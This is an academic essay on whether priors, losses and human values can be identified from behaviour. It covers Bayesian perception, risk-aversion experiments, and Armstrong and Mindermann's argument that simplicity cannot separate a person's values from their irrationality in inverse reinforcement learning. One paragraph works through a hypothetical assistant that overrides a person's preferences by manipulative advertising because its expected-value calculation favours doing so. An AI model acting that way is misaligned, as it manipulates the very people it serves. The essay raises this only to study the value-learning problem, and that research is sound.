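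In the simplest version of the scheme, Friston and colleagues write the optimal policy into the agent's beliefs about how one state will follow another. Any policy could be written in, including a dominated one, so the "prior" recovered from behaviour would only redescribe the behaviour. Friston and colleagues make a similar complaint about reward, which they say is circular because optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They respond by deriving the prior beliefs from a further principle, that agents act to reduce their uncertainty. This would narrow the possible priors only if the principle fixed them independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

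Some priors also cannot be turned back into a cost. A value function gives each state a fixed number, so an agent that always moves to a state with a higher value can never return to its starting point. Friston and colleagues note that walking and writing contain circular movements, which prior beliefs about a trajectory can describe but a value function of states cannot.

Another difference appears in *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013), where agents minimise the divergence between the states they desire and the states they can attain. Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B a utility of 0, which translates into a desired distribution where A occurs 88% of the time. Someone who maximises expected utility will choose a guaranteed A over a gamble with an 88% chance of A and otherwise B. An agent that minimises the divergence will choose the gamble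 because it matches the desired distribution exactly, so an experiment could distinguish the two.

The theorem also affects how researchers describe mental illness. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, argue that pathological behaviour is compatible with Bayes-optimal inference, because the fault may lie in a person's prior beliefs. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* points out that any behaviour is optimal for some priors and some utility function, yet in conditions such as drug-induced psychosis or dementia the inference itself has probably broken down. Admissibility offers a partial test. If a clinician could independently establish a patient's losses and likelihood, unusual priors alone could not explain a dominated policy.

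### Swaps that would have paid better

Experimenters can pay for correct answers and set how often each stimulus occurs, but they cannot see what information a person picks up. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) shows that her choices can still be tested. They are consistent with Bayesian expected-utility maximisation, for some information she could have had, only if she could not have done better by replacing one choice with another every time she made it, such as choosing right on every occasion when she chose left.

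The logic is clearest in a case that Caplin and Martin (2011) analyse in a draft with the same title. A better prize and a worse one lie on opposite sides, and the better one is on the left in 80% of trials. Suppose a person chooses left in 80% of the trials where the better prize is on the left, and in 30% of those where it is on the right. In 100 trials her choices are as follows.

| | Better prize on the left | Better prize on the right |
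|---|---|---|
| She chooses left | 64 | 6 |
| She chooses right | 16 | 14 |

She gets the better prize 78 times, but she would have got it 80 times by always choosing left. Poor eyesight cannot explain this. Each time she chose right, she must have thought the better prize at least as likely to be on the right as on the left. If her beliefs match the true frequencies, the better prize must then have been on the right in at least half of those 30 trials, but it was there in only 14 and on the left in the other 16. If she had chosen left in 90% of the trials when the better prize was on the left, the 16 would become 8 and she would pass.

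In this case some choices fail the test even when the researcher doesn't know which prize the person prefers. If she chooses left in 30% of the trials when the first prize is on the right, and in more than 7.5% but fewer than 82.5% of the trials when it is on the left, no preference for either prize can explain her choices. Caplin and Martin have to exclude a person who values the two prizes equally, because any choices would be optimal for her, as they are under a constant loss.

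All of this assumes that her beliefs match the frequencies. If she thought the better prize was equally likely to be on either side, the 78 correct choices would be consistent with optimal behaviour. So the claim that every behaviour is optimal for some prior and loss fails here only because the experimenter has fixed the prior and excluded a constant utility.

Leaving the information free also makes the test weak. When a tone plays on half of the trials and both errors are equally bad, a listener passes as long as her hit rate is at least as high as her false-alarm rate. The listener with 27% hits and 5.5% false alarms passes, although she says yes far too rarely if her noise is Gaussian and her d′ is 1. She might hear some tones clearly and the rest hardly at all, and then saying no when in doubt would not increase her expected loss.

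*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applied the condition to published experiments. In one, 52 people judged whether a display of 100 balls contained 51 red and 49 blue or the reverse. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $40. At 5 points, people were right in 67% of trials, and they were right more often than wrong whichever colour they named, so switching either answer to the other would not have raised their expected score. The choices met the condition in all but one of the 13 data sets and subsets. But the researchers pooled the participants, which makes the test easier to pass, because other people's good choices can hide a switch that would have raised one person's score.

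They then tested a stricter condition, that people have the same information whatever the reward. In this experiment and most of the others, this implies that accuracy should not depend on the reward. Accuracy in the ball task instead rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. Caplin and colleagues rejected the condition for judging the balls, comparing the numbers of different shapes and counting dots. They could not reject it for judging angles or checking equations, where people were already more than 80% accurate at the lowest reward.

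A researcher who raises payments to make participants adopt a particular loss function may also make them look harder, which would change their sensory noise. Measuring the noise separately at each level of payment would show whether this has happened.

### Fitting anything and finding nothing

Critics of Bayesian psychology have argued that its models can fit anything. Zednik and Jäkel review the debate in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*. Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that the models describe what people do without specifying the mechanisms behind it. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called them "just-so stories" in 2012, arguing that modellers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the loss to suit the data.

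An example from Zednik and Jäkel shows how easily a modeller can make behaviour look optimal by adjusting the prior or the loss. Participants sort bars into two equally common categories. Short bars have a mean length of 10 centimetres and long bars a mean of 12, both with an SD of 1, so the ideal cut-off is 11. Suppose a participant's cut-off is 11.5. A modeller can explain it by assuming that the participant expects only 27% of bars to be long, or that they treat calling a short bar long as 2.7 times as bad as the opposite error. If the participant's answers also change gradually around the cut-off instead of abruptly, the modeller can add sensory noise.

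A modeller who stops there has explained nothing. But suppose she keeps the fitted value and the experimenter moves the mean of the long bars to 11 centimetres. The ideal cut-off falls to 10.5, but the cut-off predicted by either the unusual prior or the unusual cost stays at 11.5. If the participant just habitually places her cut-off half a centimetre too high, it will move to 11. A cut-off of 11 would refute both Bayesian explanations, and a cut-off of 11.5 would support both equally. The model is therefore falsifiable, but nobody can tell the effect of its prior from that of its cost by observing choices.

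A model can also be unfalsifiable even though its parameters are identifiable. Suppose a psychologist describes a listener by a d′ and a criterion, and lets both take new values in every condition. Every pair of hit and false alarm rates between 0% and 100% corresponds to exactly one pair of values (d′ is negative if false alarms outnumber hits). With enough trials the psychologist can estimate both values precisely, but no result could prove the model wrong. It becomes falsifiable if he requires d′ to stay the same when only the payments change, though given the experiments with rewards, he would have to check that assumption.

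Testing at extra noise levels or measuring motor noise may make a model identifiable, but making an unfalsifiable model falsifiable requires restricting what its parts can do. The replies to the critics mostly concern falsifiability, and they differ in what they restrict.

Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget responded in 2012 that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. Comparing models is good advice, but a comparison is informative only if the Bayesian model is no more flexible than the alternative or is penalised for its extra flexibility.

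In 2017, Sean Tauber and colleagues proposed giving up the claim that people are optimal. They argued that a Bayesian model can be purely descriptive. It can state a psychological theory about what people believe and how they use those beliefs, which researchers then test against other theories. Acerbi and colleagues compared models of this kind in their study of suboptimal inference. They first showed, without fitting a model, that their participants fell short of the best possible performance. All of their candidate observers used Bayes' rule to form a posterior, but some then departed from the optimal decision. One type chooses each answer with a probability equal to her posterior probability that it is correct. If her posterior for a tone is 75%, she says yes 75% of the time and is right 62.5% of the time, whereas always saying yes would make her right 75% of the time. Dropping optimality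 avoids the criticism that the models make people look better than they are, but it adds another unknown, the decision rule, to the prior, the noise and the loss.

Zednik and Jäkel reply that an ideal observer is only a starting point. Researchers adjust it until it fits, then use it to develop testable hypotheses about the steps the brain carries out and the neurons involved. Zednik and Jäkel concede that the adjustments are often unsystematic, that success is not guaranteed, and that different researchers may reach conflicting explanations.

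Defenders of the free-energy principle make a similar distinction between a framework and the models built within it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports the criticism that active inference's predictions differ too little from those of other theories, and Friston's response that the principle is a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics. Evidence can, however, refute a particular *generative model*, which specifies an agent's prior and likelihood.

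The complete class theorem does not determine which generative model researchers should use. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to interpret any network whose activity and plasticity minimise the same cost function as performing Bayesian inference, but acknowledges that researchers still have to choose the form of the generative model. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* does this for cultured cortical cells from rat embryos. The researchers fitted a network model to the cells' responses to stimulation, derived a generative model from it, and judged that model by its predictive validity. Correct predictions of responses that were not used in the fitting are evidence for the derived model. The existence of some Bayesian description of the cells is not evidence for it, because the theorem implies that one exists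 for any network of this kind.

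## Inferring human values when human rationality is unknown

A student can take $10 or a 58% chance of winning $19. The gamble is worth $11.02 on average, but she takes the $10. She may dislike risk, or she may have only a rough sense of how much bigger $19 is than $10 and so misjudge the gamble. An adviser should respect her choice in the first case and correct it in the second. Here the researcher wants to know what the person values, and flaws in her judgement make that harder to infer.

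### A refused gamble

Economists usually attribute such refusals to people's preferences. An extra dollar is worth less to people the more money they have, so a possible gain adds less utility than an equal loss would remove. But this effect is tiny when the stakes are small. If the student has $50,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she should accept the gamble once it pays about a tenth of a cent more than the fair amount, $17.24. Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that anyone whose utility curves enough to explain such refusals would also have to turn down extremely favourable gambles with moderately large losses.

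Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that the student misperceives the amounts the way people misperceive durations and distances. She reads "$19" correctly, but when she judges the gamble by intuition instead of doing the arithmetic, she relies on an approximate sense of size, which is noisy on a logarithmic scale. She combines it with a lognormal prior over the sums she might be offered and, having no dislike of risk, chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

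Suppose the noise has a log-scale SD of 0.2 and the prior has one of 0.4. Her weight on the measurement is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, so a payoff 1.9 times as large as another typically seems only 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, times as large. The gamble then seems to be worth 0.58 × 1.67 = 0.97 times the certain $10, and she refuses it more often than not. In general,

P(she accepts) = Φ([ln(X/C) − ln(1/p)/w] / (√2 × noise SD))

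where X is the prize, p its probability, C the certain amount and w her weight on the measurement. Here she accepts on about 45% of trials, and she accepts half the time when the prize is $19.76. The percentage by which the prize must exceed the fair amount is the same for any small stake, so the model avoids Rabin's problem.

A preference can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose a second student values a gain of x dollars at x^0.8, perceives the amounts perfectly, and has valuations that fluctuate randomly with a log-scale SD of 0.16. She accepts every gamble with the same probability as the first student, so an experiment with a single noise level can't distinguish them. But if the noise doubles, the first student's weight falls to 0.5 and she wants a prize of $29.73, while the second still wants $19.76 but chooses less consistently.

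Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 students at Columbia University. Each student made several hundred choices between a guaranteed amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. Khaw and colleagues avoided round numbers to discourage mental arithmetic, and repeated every choice in random order to see how often each person changed their mind. As predicted, the chance of accepting the gamble depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the guaranteed amount. The acceptance curve for the highest guaranteed amount was somewhat flatter than the others, perhaps because people thought prizes above $50 were less likely than a lognormal prior implies.

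The usual taste model adds random noise of a fixed size to the utility of each option, so it predicts that people choose more consistently at higher stakes, where the differences in utility are larger. With utility x^0.8, the differences would be four times as large at $31.40 as at $5.55. The perceptual model fitted the choices much better than two models of this kind, but that doesn't rule out the second student, whose noise grows with the stakes.

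The link between noise and caution is better evidence. The students who chose less consistently were generally more reluctant to gamble, which the perceptual model predicts and the taste models don't. Khaw and colleagues report that Garcia and colleagues replicated this in 2018, and could also predict people's consistency and caution from how accurately they compared numbers in a separate task. Several experiments found that people became more cautious when they had to remember a list of letters or digits while choosing. Olschewski and colleagues found in 2018 that this kind of memory task made people less consistent but increased their caution only slightly and not significantly. Khaw and colleagues reply that this analysis relied on a taste model that had fitted their own data worse.

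Frydman and Jin found in 2019 that choices became more consistent when the amounts varied over a narrower range. Khaw and colleagues can explain this by letting the noise shrink in proportion to the range. But the weight w and the prize at which the student is indifferent then stay the same, so this finding doesn't distinguish a misperception from a taste.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) later asked people how much they would pay for a lottery (*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*). This time, the size of the stakes affected whether people bid above or below the lottery's average value, and by how much. They attribute this to noise too, and say their model explains why stakes matter more for bids than for choices between two options.

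These experiments make it likely that some of the apparent dislike of small risks is misperception. But they compare a few specific models, all of which assume that people choose sensibly given what they perceive and want. If we don't know how sensible people are, we lose much more than the ability to tell the two students apart.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this general problem. They focus on AI systems that learn what people want through inverse reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. A system has to infer people's goals if it is meant to do better than them or help them in new situations, but a system meant only to copy people could learn their behaviour directly.

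They describe a person by two functions. The *reward function* R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy*, which specifies an action for every state. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An outsider sees at most the policy, and a pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if

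p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the outsider already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never occur. Observing more behaviour therefore can't resolve any ambiguity that remains.

Their first theorem states that, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so the policy alone cannot rule out any reward function. The theorem also states that, for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

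An assistant who has to act on a person's behalf might hope to find a cautious policy that is reasonably good under every reward function. This isn't possible either. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the highest value anyone could achieve under a reward function and the value that the policy achieves. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for any policy,

its largest regret over all reward functions ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy has under any reward function

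We can see why by pairing each reward function with its negative. Of all the reward functions, one has the widest gap, D, between its best and worst policies. If a policy's regret under this function is r, the policy exceeds the worst one by D − r. Negating the function swaps the best and worst policies, so the policy's regret becomes D − r. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

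For example, if an assistant orders one of two dishes for a stranger, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the stranger gets a dish worth −1 instead of one worth 1. Always ordering the same dish risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method guarantees less.

### Six explanations of one lunch

Suppose a man in a canteen takes fruit or cake, whichever is at the front of the counter. The natural explanation is that he slightly prefers one of them, perhaps fruit, but tends to grab what is nearest. Say that fruit is worth 0.5 to him and cake 0.3, and that his planner adds 0.4 to whichever is at the front before picking the higher total. When the cake is at the front, he takes it because its total is 0.7 and the fruit's is 0.5.

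Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward that are compatible with any policy. The first has a planner that returns the policy regardless of the reward, and a reward of zero for everything. The second has a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both parts of the second, so that the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward and the person's actual choices have a reward of −1. The table gives all three for the man in the canteen, along with three less artificial explanations.

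| Explanation | Planner | Reward when fruit is at the front | Reward when cake is at the front | Taking the cake at the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers fruit, grabs what is near | highest reward, after adding 0.4 to the front item | fruit 0.5, cake 0.3 | fruit 0.5, cake 0.3 | a mistake that costs him 0.2 |
| Wants nothing | front item, whatever the reward | 0 for both | 0 for both | neither good nor bad |
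| Wants to do what he does | highest reward | fruit 1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake 1 | the right choice by 1 |
| Wants the opposite, always fails | lowest reward | fruit −1, cake 0 | fruit 0, cake −1 | a mistake that costs him 1 |
| Prefers cake, chooses backwards | lowest reward, after subtracting 0.4 from the front item | fruit −0.5, cake −0.3 | fruit −0.5, cake −0.3 | the right choice by 0.2 |
| Prefers fruit, dislikes reaching | highest reward | fruit 0.9, cake 0.3 | fruit 0.5, cake 0.7 | the right choice by 0.2 |

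All six explanations predict the same lunches. The last is the hardest to dismiss, because people do value convenience. It differs from the first only in treating the 0.4 as part of his reward, something he cares about, rather than as a bias in his planner. If a sign reminded him to reach past the cake, he would gain 0.2 under the first explanation and lose 0.2 under the last. The student's gamble is ambiguous in the same way, because the factor of 0.8 can be a distortion in her planner or a curve in her reward.

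The pair with both signs reversed looks plausible in a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, though it looks absurd in a canteen. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been playing with great confidence. She stays in the hand. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the four tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain her choice.

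The choice of explanation matters even more if an assistant can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that could replace someone's behaviour with a new policy, for example through manipulative advertising. The new behaviour could mean that the person now wants what they do, or that their reward function is unchanged and the assistant has overridden it, in which case their regret is high. Suppose the assistant gives the first reading a probability of only 1%. It can achieve a reward of 0.5 for the person as they are, or it can override them with a desire that it can satisfy perfectly, for a reward of 1, while their original reward falls to 0.498. Overriding them has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498 = 0.503, so the assistant does it.

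### Why simplicity does not settle it

The first theorem has the form of a *no free lunch* theorem, which says that no method of learning beats any other if every possibility is equally likely. Researchers normally get around such theorems by preferring simple explanations, and the explanation that a man wants nothing and just follows a complete list of instructions does not seem simple. Armstrong and Mindermann's new contribution is the argument that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

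They measure the simplicity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of complexity. The argument has four steps.

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy if we apply the planner to the reward. This instruction is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
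2. We can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "return this policy" or "give 1 to the action that this policy picks". The degenerate pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them close to the minimum.
3. Reversing the planner and the reward of any pair takes only two short instructions, so a reasonable pair and its reversal have similar complexity.
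4. A reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements of what is rational, is much more complex than the policy.

If all four hold, a simplicity prior will favour a degenerate pair over the reasonable one. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, each degenerate pair takes 100 more bits, and the reasonable pair takes 10,000 more. The prior then favours each degenerate pair over the reasonable one by a factor of 2^9,900.

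The first three steps depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single symbol "0" could stand for the reasonable pair, and every other pair could take a very long program. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the proof to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate and reversed pairs add at most c bits. They prove that the degenerate pairs are then within c bits of the simplest pair, and that a pair and its reversal are within c bits of each other. They judge that c is small enough, but they don't calculate it for any language or offer a formal test of how small it must be. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 20 bits changes the prior probability by a factor of about a million.

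Armstrong and Mindermann present the fourth step as a conjecture. They argue that a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably already solve the problem, so they support the conjecture with qualitative reasons. One is that biases are intricate. In a study by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of such effects in every situation, while the degenerate pairs imply the same regret everywhere.

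Even someone who knew a person's whole policy would have to make many further choices to arrive at a reasonable account of that person's values and rationality. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over gambles, the respondents disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account based on one person's judgement therefore reflects the judge as well as the person judged. People have also been trying to infer wants from behaviour for a very long time, and nobody has found a simple procedure.

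Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but not the planner that ignores rewards, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring only the reward to be simple would still allow a reward of zero, which is as simple as possible. The greedy planner is equally simple, so requiring only the planner to be simple wouldn't exclude the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a pair that describes the man as wanting nothing on some days and wanting to do what he does on others, with the days chosen to balance the complexity of the planner and the reward.

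### Replies to the argument

NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of the submitted version. One reviewer complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without human data. Another found the first theorem and the regret bound too close to results Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and considered the simplicity argument the real contribution. This reviewer wanted better support for the assumption that a person's biases remain complex once we know the policy, and limits on the size of the constants. After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted the explanation of the assumption and raised the score.

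Critics have also replied that the fourth step doesn't follow from the reasons for it. A reasonable pair is complex, but so is human behaviour, and the pair need not be more complex than the simplest program that generates the behaviour. If people really do work by planning towards rewards, the shortest program for the man's policy might consist of his actual planner and his actual reward. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus some extra instructions, so the simplicity prior would favour the true pair. This could be true even though the pair contains more information than the policy, because the shortest program for an output often involves information that the output doesn't reveal.

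The critics add that the same argument would show that a preference for simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they could explain any history of the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that then happens. A short instruction is also enough to build this pair from the history. Physicists, too, have long searched for a complete theory without success.

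A defender can answer that physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, and that simplicity may work perfectly well for the corresponding task of predicting the policy. Dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is an extra step, which would remain even with infinite data and computing power. This answer is incomplete, because physicists also ask what would have happened under different starting conditions, and for that they need to separate the conditions from the laws.

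A second answer is that if the reasonable pair is no more complex than the policy, there must be a short way to get from the policy to a list of the person's biases, since the pair contains that list. Nobody has found one, but this is only weak evidence against the critics, because nobody has written down a complete human policy to start from either.

The reversed pair is more troublesome for the critics. Suppose the shortest program for the man's lunches does consist of a planner that picks the highest total and a reward function that gives fruit 0.5 and cake 0.3. If we replace "highest" with "lowest" and change the sign of every number, the new program is about the same length. A simplicity prior would then give roughly even odds that he prefers fruit or that he prefers cake and picks what he likes least. In physics, we could call the electron's charge positive and change every other sign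 to match without affecting any prediction, but here the sign determines whether an assistant should order the man fruit or cake.

The shortest program for a human being may also not contain a planner and a reward at all, since brains didn't evolve to fit this description. The program might have many interacting parts, and we would still have to decide which of them count as what the person wants and which count as obstacles to getting it. So even if the critics are right that the simplest explanation is the true one, it might not show what the person wants.

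Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. In the "easy" version of the problem, we know everything a person would do and have unlimited computation, but we still have no guidance about how to separate the good part of human decisions from the bad part. Christiano recommends that researchers pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from. The two are connected. In the canteen example, an assistant can improve on the man's choices only if some of them are mistakes, and without a model of his mistakes, the best-fitting explanation is that he wants to do exactly what he does.

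One response is to examine the algorithm inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it's high, and the other estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it's low. Reading her program would show whether she wanted to win money or lose to Bob. But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. Researchers who look for a prior in neural recordings face the same problem.

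### Why more situations do not help

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the order of a person's preferences unchanged. Others arise because one situation reveals only some preferences. If a man always takes the fruit when it's the only food on offer, we learn nothing about whether he prefers it to cake. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that if a person acts optimally, researchers can resolve this second kind of ambiguity by observing that person in enough different situations.

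The canteen could try the same with the man who grabs what is nearest, by putting the fruit and the cake side by side. He would take the fruit if he slightly prefers it. That would rule out a preference for cake if we already knew that his planner adds a bonus to the nearest item and otherwise picks what he likes most. But all six explanations can fit whatever he does. If he "wants to do what he does", he now also wants to take the fruit when the two are side by side, and if he chooses backwards, he still prefers cake. Each new situation adds lines to the policy, and the degenerate pairs can be extended to fit them.

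Under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumptions, observing a person in new situations can't help separate their values from their rationality, because the outsider already knows how the person behaves in every situation, including any new one. In perception, by contrast, observing behaviour at a second noise level was usually enough to identify the observer's prior, sensory noise and loss function.

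### Where the two problems differ

The parts of the two problems correspond closely.

| | Perception | Values |
|---|---|---|
| What the person is trying to do | avoid loss | gain reward |
| How she gets from there to an action | prior, sensory noise and Bayesian inference | planner |
| What the researcher sees | the responses to each stimulus | the policy |
| What the researcher usually wants to know | the prior and the noise | the reward |
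| What counts as an error | distance from a true stimulus that the researcher chose | nothing that the researcher can check independently |

The difference is how much the researcher fixes in advance. Hahn and colleagues in effect allow only Bayesian planners, which differ in the prior and the encoding, and rewards that differ in one exponent. Researchers can therefore distinguish the candidate pairs of planner and reward by observing behaviour at a second noise level.

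The ambiguity returns as we relax these restrictions. A loss that varies with the stimulus cannot be separated from the prior, and an error in the assumed noise can look like a steeper or shallower loss. If the observer may follow any rule, the planner is unrestricted, and Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem applies to her as much as to the man in the canteen. The constant loss, under which every answer is optimal, resembles the case of the man who wants nothing. The loss that is zero only for the answer "seven metres" resembles the case of the man who wants to do what he does.

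The perceptual theorems avoid the pessimistic result about values by assuming a planner, so they don't refute it. Khaw and colleagues also assume a planner, for gambles. They assume that the student wants money and chooses optimally given her noisy sense of it, which lets a single noise level account for both her caution and her inconsistency. Their data favour this account over equally specific alternatives, but no data could favour it over the hypothesis that she likes declining 55% of such gambles for its own sake.

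The main difference is how safe the assumption is. A researcher could explain a listener's answers by supposing that she wants to be wrong and mistakenly picks the answer most likely to be right. Nobody takes this seriously, because the experimenter asked her to detect tones and can check when they played. The man in the canteen was given no instructions, and there is no correct choice to compare with his.

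## Assumptions that make values recoverable from imperfect choices

Six explanations fitted the man's lunches because nothing limited how his wants might lead to his actions. To recover what a person values, researchers have to assume some limit. They have assumed a particular form of irrationality, relied on choices that people make when they are unsure, measured biases in tasks where they already know the person's goal, and modelled what the person believes. Each of these assumptions excludes some explanations, and a false one causes errors in the inferred values.

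### Mistakes that follow a formula

The most common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*. It says that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), so she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With two options,

P(she picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β measures her consistency. Because β is positive, she cannot systematically choose what she likes least. Someone who wanted nothing would choose at random, so the man who follows a fixed rule and wants nothing is excluded too.

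Suppose β is 1 and a woman picks tea over coffee on 73% of days. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee. If she never made mistakes, she would pick tea every day, and we would learn only that she prefers it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons with this kind of noise reveal the size of the differences in value, while error-free comparisons reveal only their order. An order is not enough to predict her choices when outcomes are uncertain. If she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, we still don't know whether she would swap a certain coffee for a coin toss between tea and water. Skalse and colleagues add that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

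A wrong β does little harm here, because it multiplies every difference by the same factor and leaves the order of her preferences unchanged. A systematic bias does more harm. Suppose the man in the canteen has a β of 5 and his planner still adds 0.4 to the value of whatever is at the front. He takes the fruit on 95% of days when it is at the front, and the cake on 73% of days when the cake is. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that being at the front is worth 0.4 to him. The researcher has then accepted the explanation in which he prefers fruit but dislikes reaching, without any evidence about reaching.

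### Enjoying the cake or planning for tomorrow

Even if a person is Boltzmann-rational, their values remain ambiguous when today's choice affects tomorrow. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains. Suppose fruit leaves people alert the next day and cake leaves them sluggish. Two men who both have a β of 1 and value tomorrow's rewards at 0.9 of today's can then have different tastes and still behave identically.

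| | Fruit lover | Cake lover who wants to be alert |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of fruit minus enjoyment of cake | 1 | −0.8 |
| Value of a day spent alert minus a sluggish one | 0 | 2 |
| Chooses fruit | 73% | 73% |
| Chooses fruit if strong coffee makes him alert every day | 73% | 31% |

For the cake lover, the alertness that fruit brings is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which outweighs the 0.8 of enjoyment he gives up and leaves an advantage of 1. In general, we can choose any number v(s) to represent how good it is in the long run to be in state s, and exactly one reward function will then fit the person's choices:

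R(s, a) = (1/β) × ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, 0.9 in the example. Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting unknowns and constraints. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n of the rewards free.

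Observing choices in a second environment can supply the missing numbers. In the table, the coffee stops lunch from affecting the next day, so only enjoyment matters and the two men behave differently. Cao and colleagues prove that choices made in two environments, or by two people with the same rewards but different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if the two cases differ enough.

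*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification fails if adjusting the reward with one set of long-run values in the first environment and a different set in the second can produce the same reward function. For example, if the weather in both environments doesn't depend on what a man eats, his choice of lunch can't show how much he minds rain. Similarly, adding an amount that depends only on the stimulus to an observer's loss never changes her answers.

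The two environments also have to differ enough to produce a detectable change in choices. If the coffee worked on only one morning in 100, the cake lover would choose fruit about 0.4 percentage points less often than before. Even with 12,000 choices in each environment, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Cao and colleagues point out that estimates from nearly identical environments are unstable for this reason.

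Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on how an action turns out, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a commuter's choices show that taking the bus is worth 2 to her on average, and the bus is late on half of all days. A punctual bus could be worth 4 and a late one 0, or a punctual one −6 and a late one 10. Under a new timetable with 90% punctuality, taking the bus would be worth 3.6 in the first case and −4.4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can be essentially arbitrary in another where the same actions have different consequences. The ambiguity is usually harmless if the researcher only wants the best policy for the environment in which the person made the choices.

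Changing the environment resembles changing the sensory noise in perception, because both change how the hidden parts combine while leaving the parts themselves fixed. A single environment combines today's enjoyment and tomorrow's benefit into one choice probability, as a single noise level combines attraction and repulsion into one bias. A second noise level helps only through small terms that shrink when the noise is low, whereas a second environment can change a choice probability from 73% to 31%. Both methods work only if the researcher fixes the planner in advance.

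### Choices made in doubt

People also reveal what they value when they don't know the right answer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. They write the loss from treating a healthy patient as c and the loss from sending a sick one home as 1 − c. A doctor who minimises her expected loss treats a patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If we know that probability for each patient, we can infer c from the probability at which she starts treating patients.

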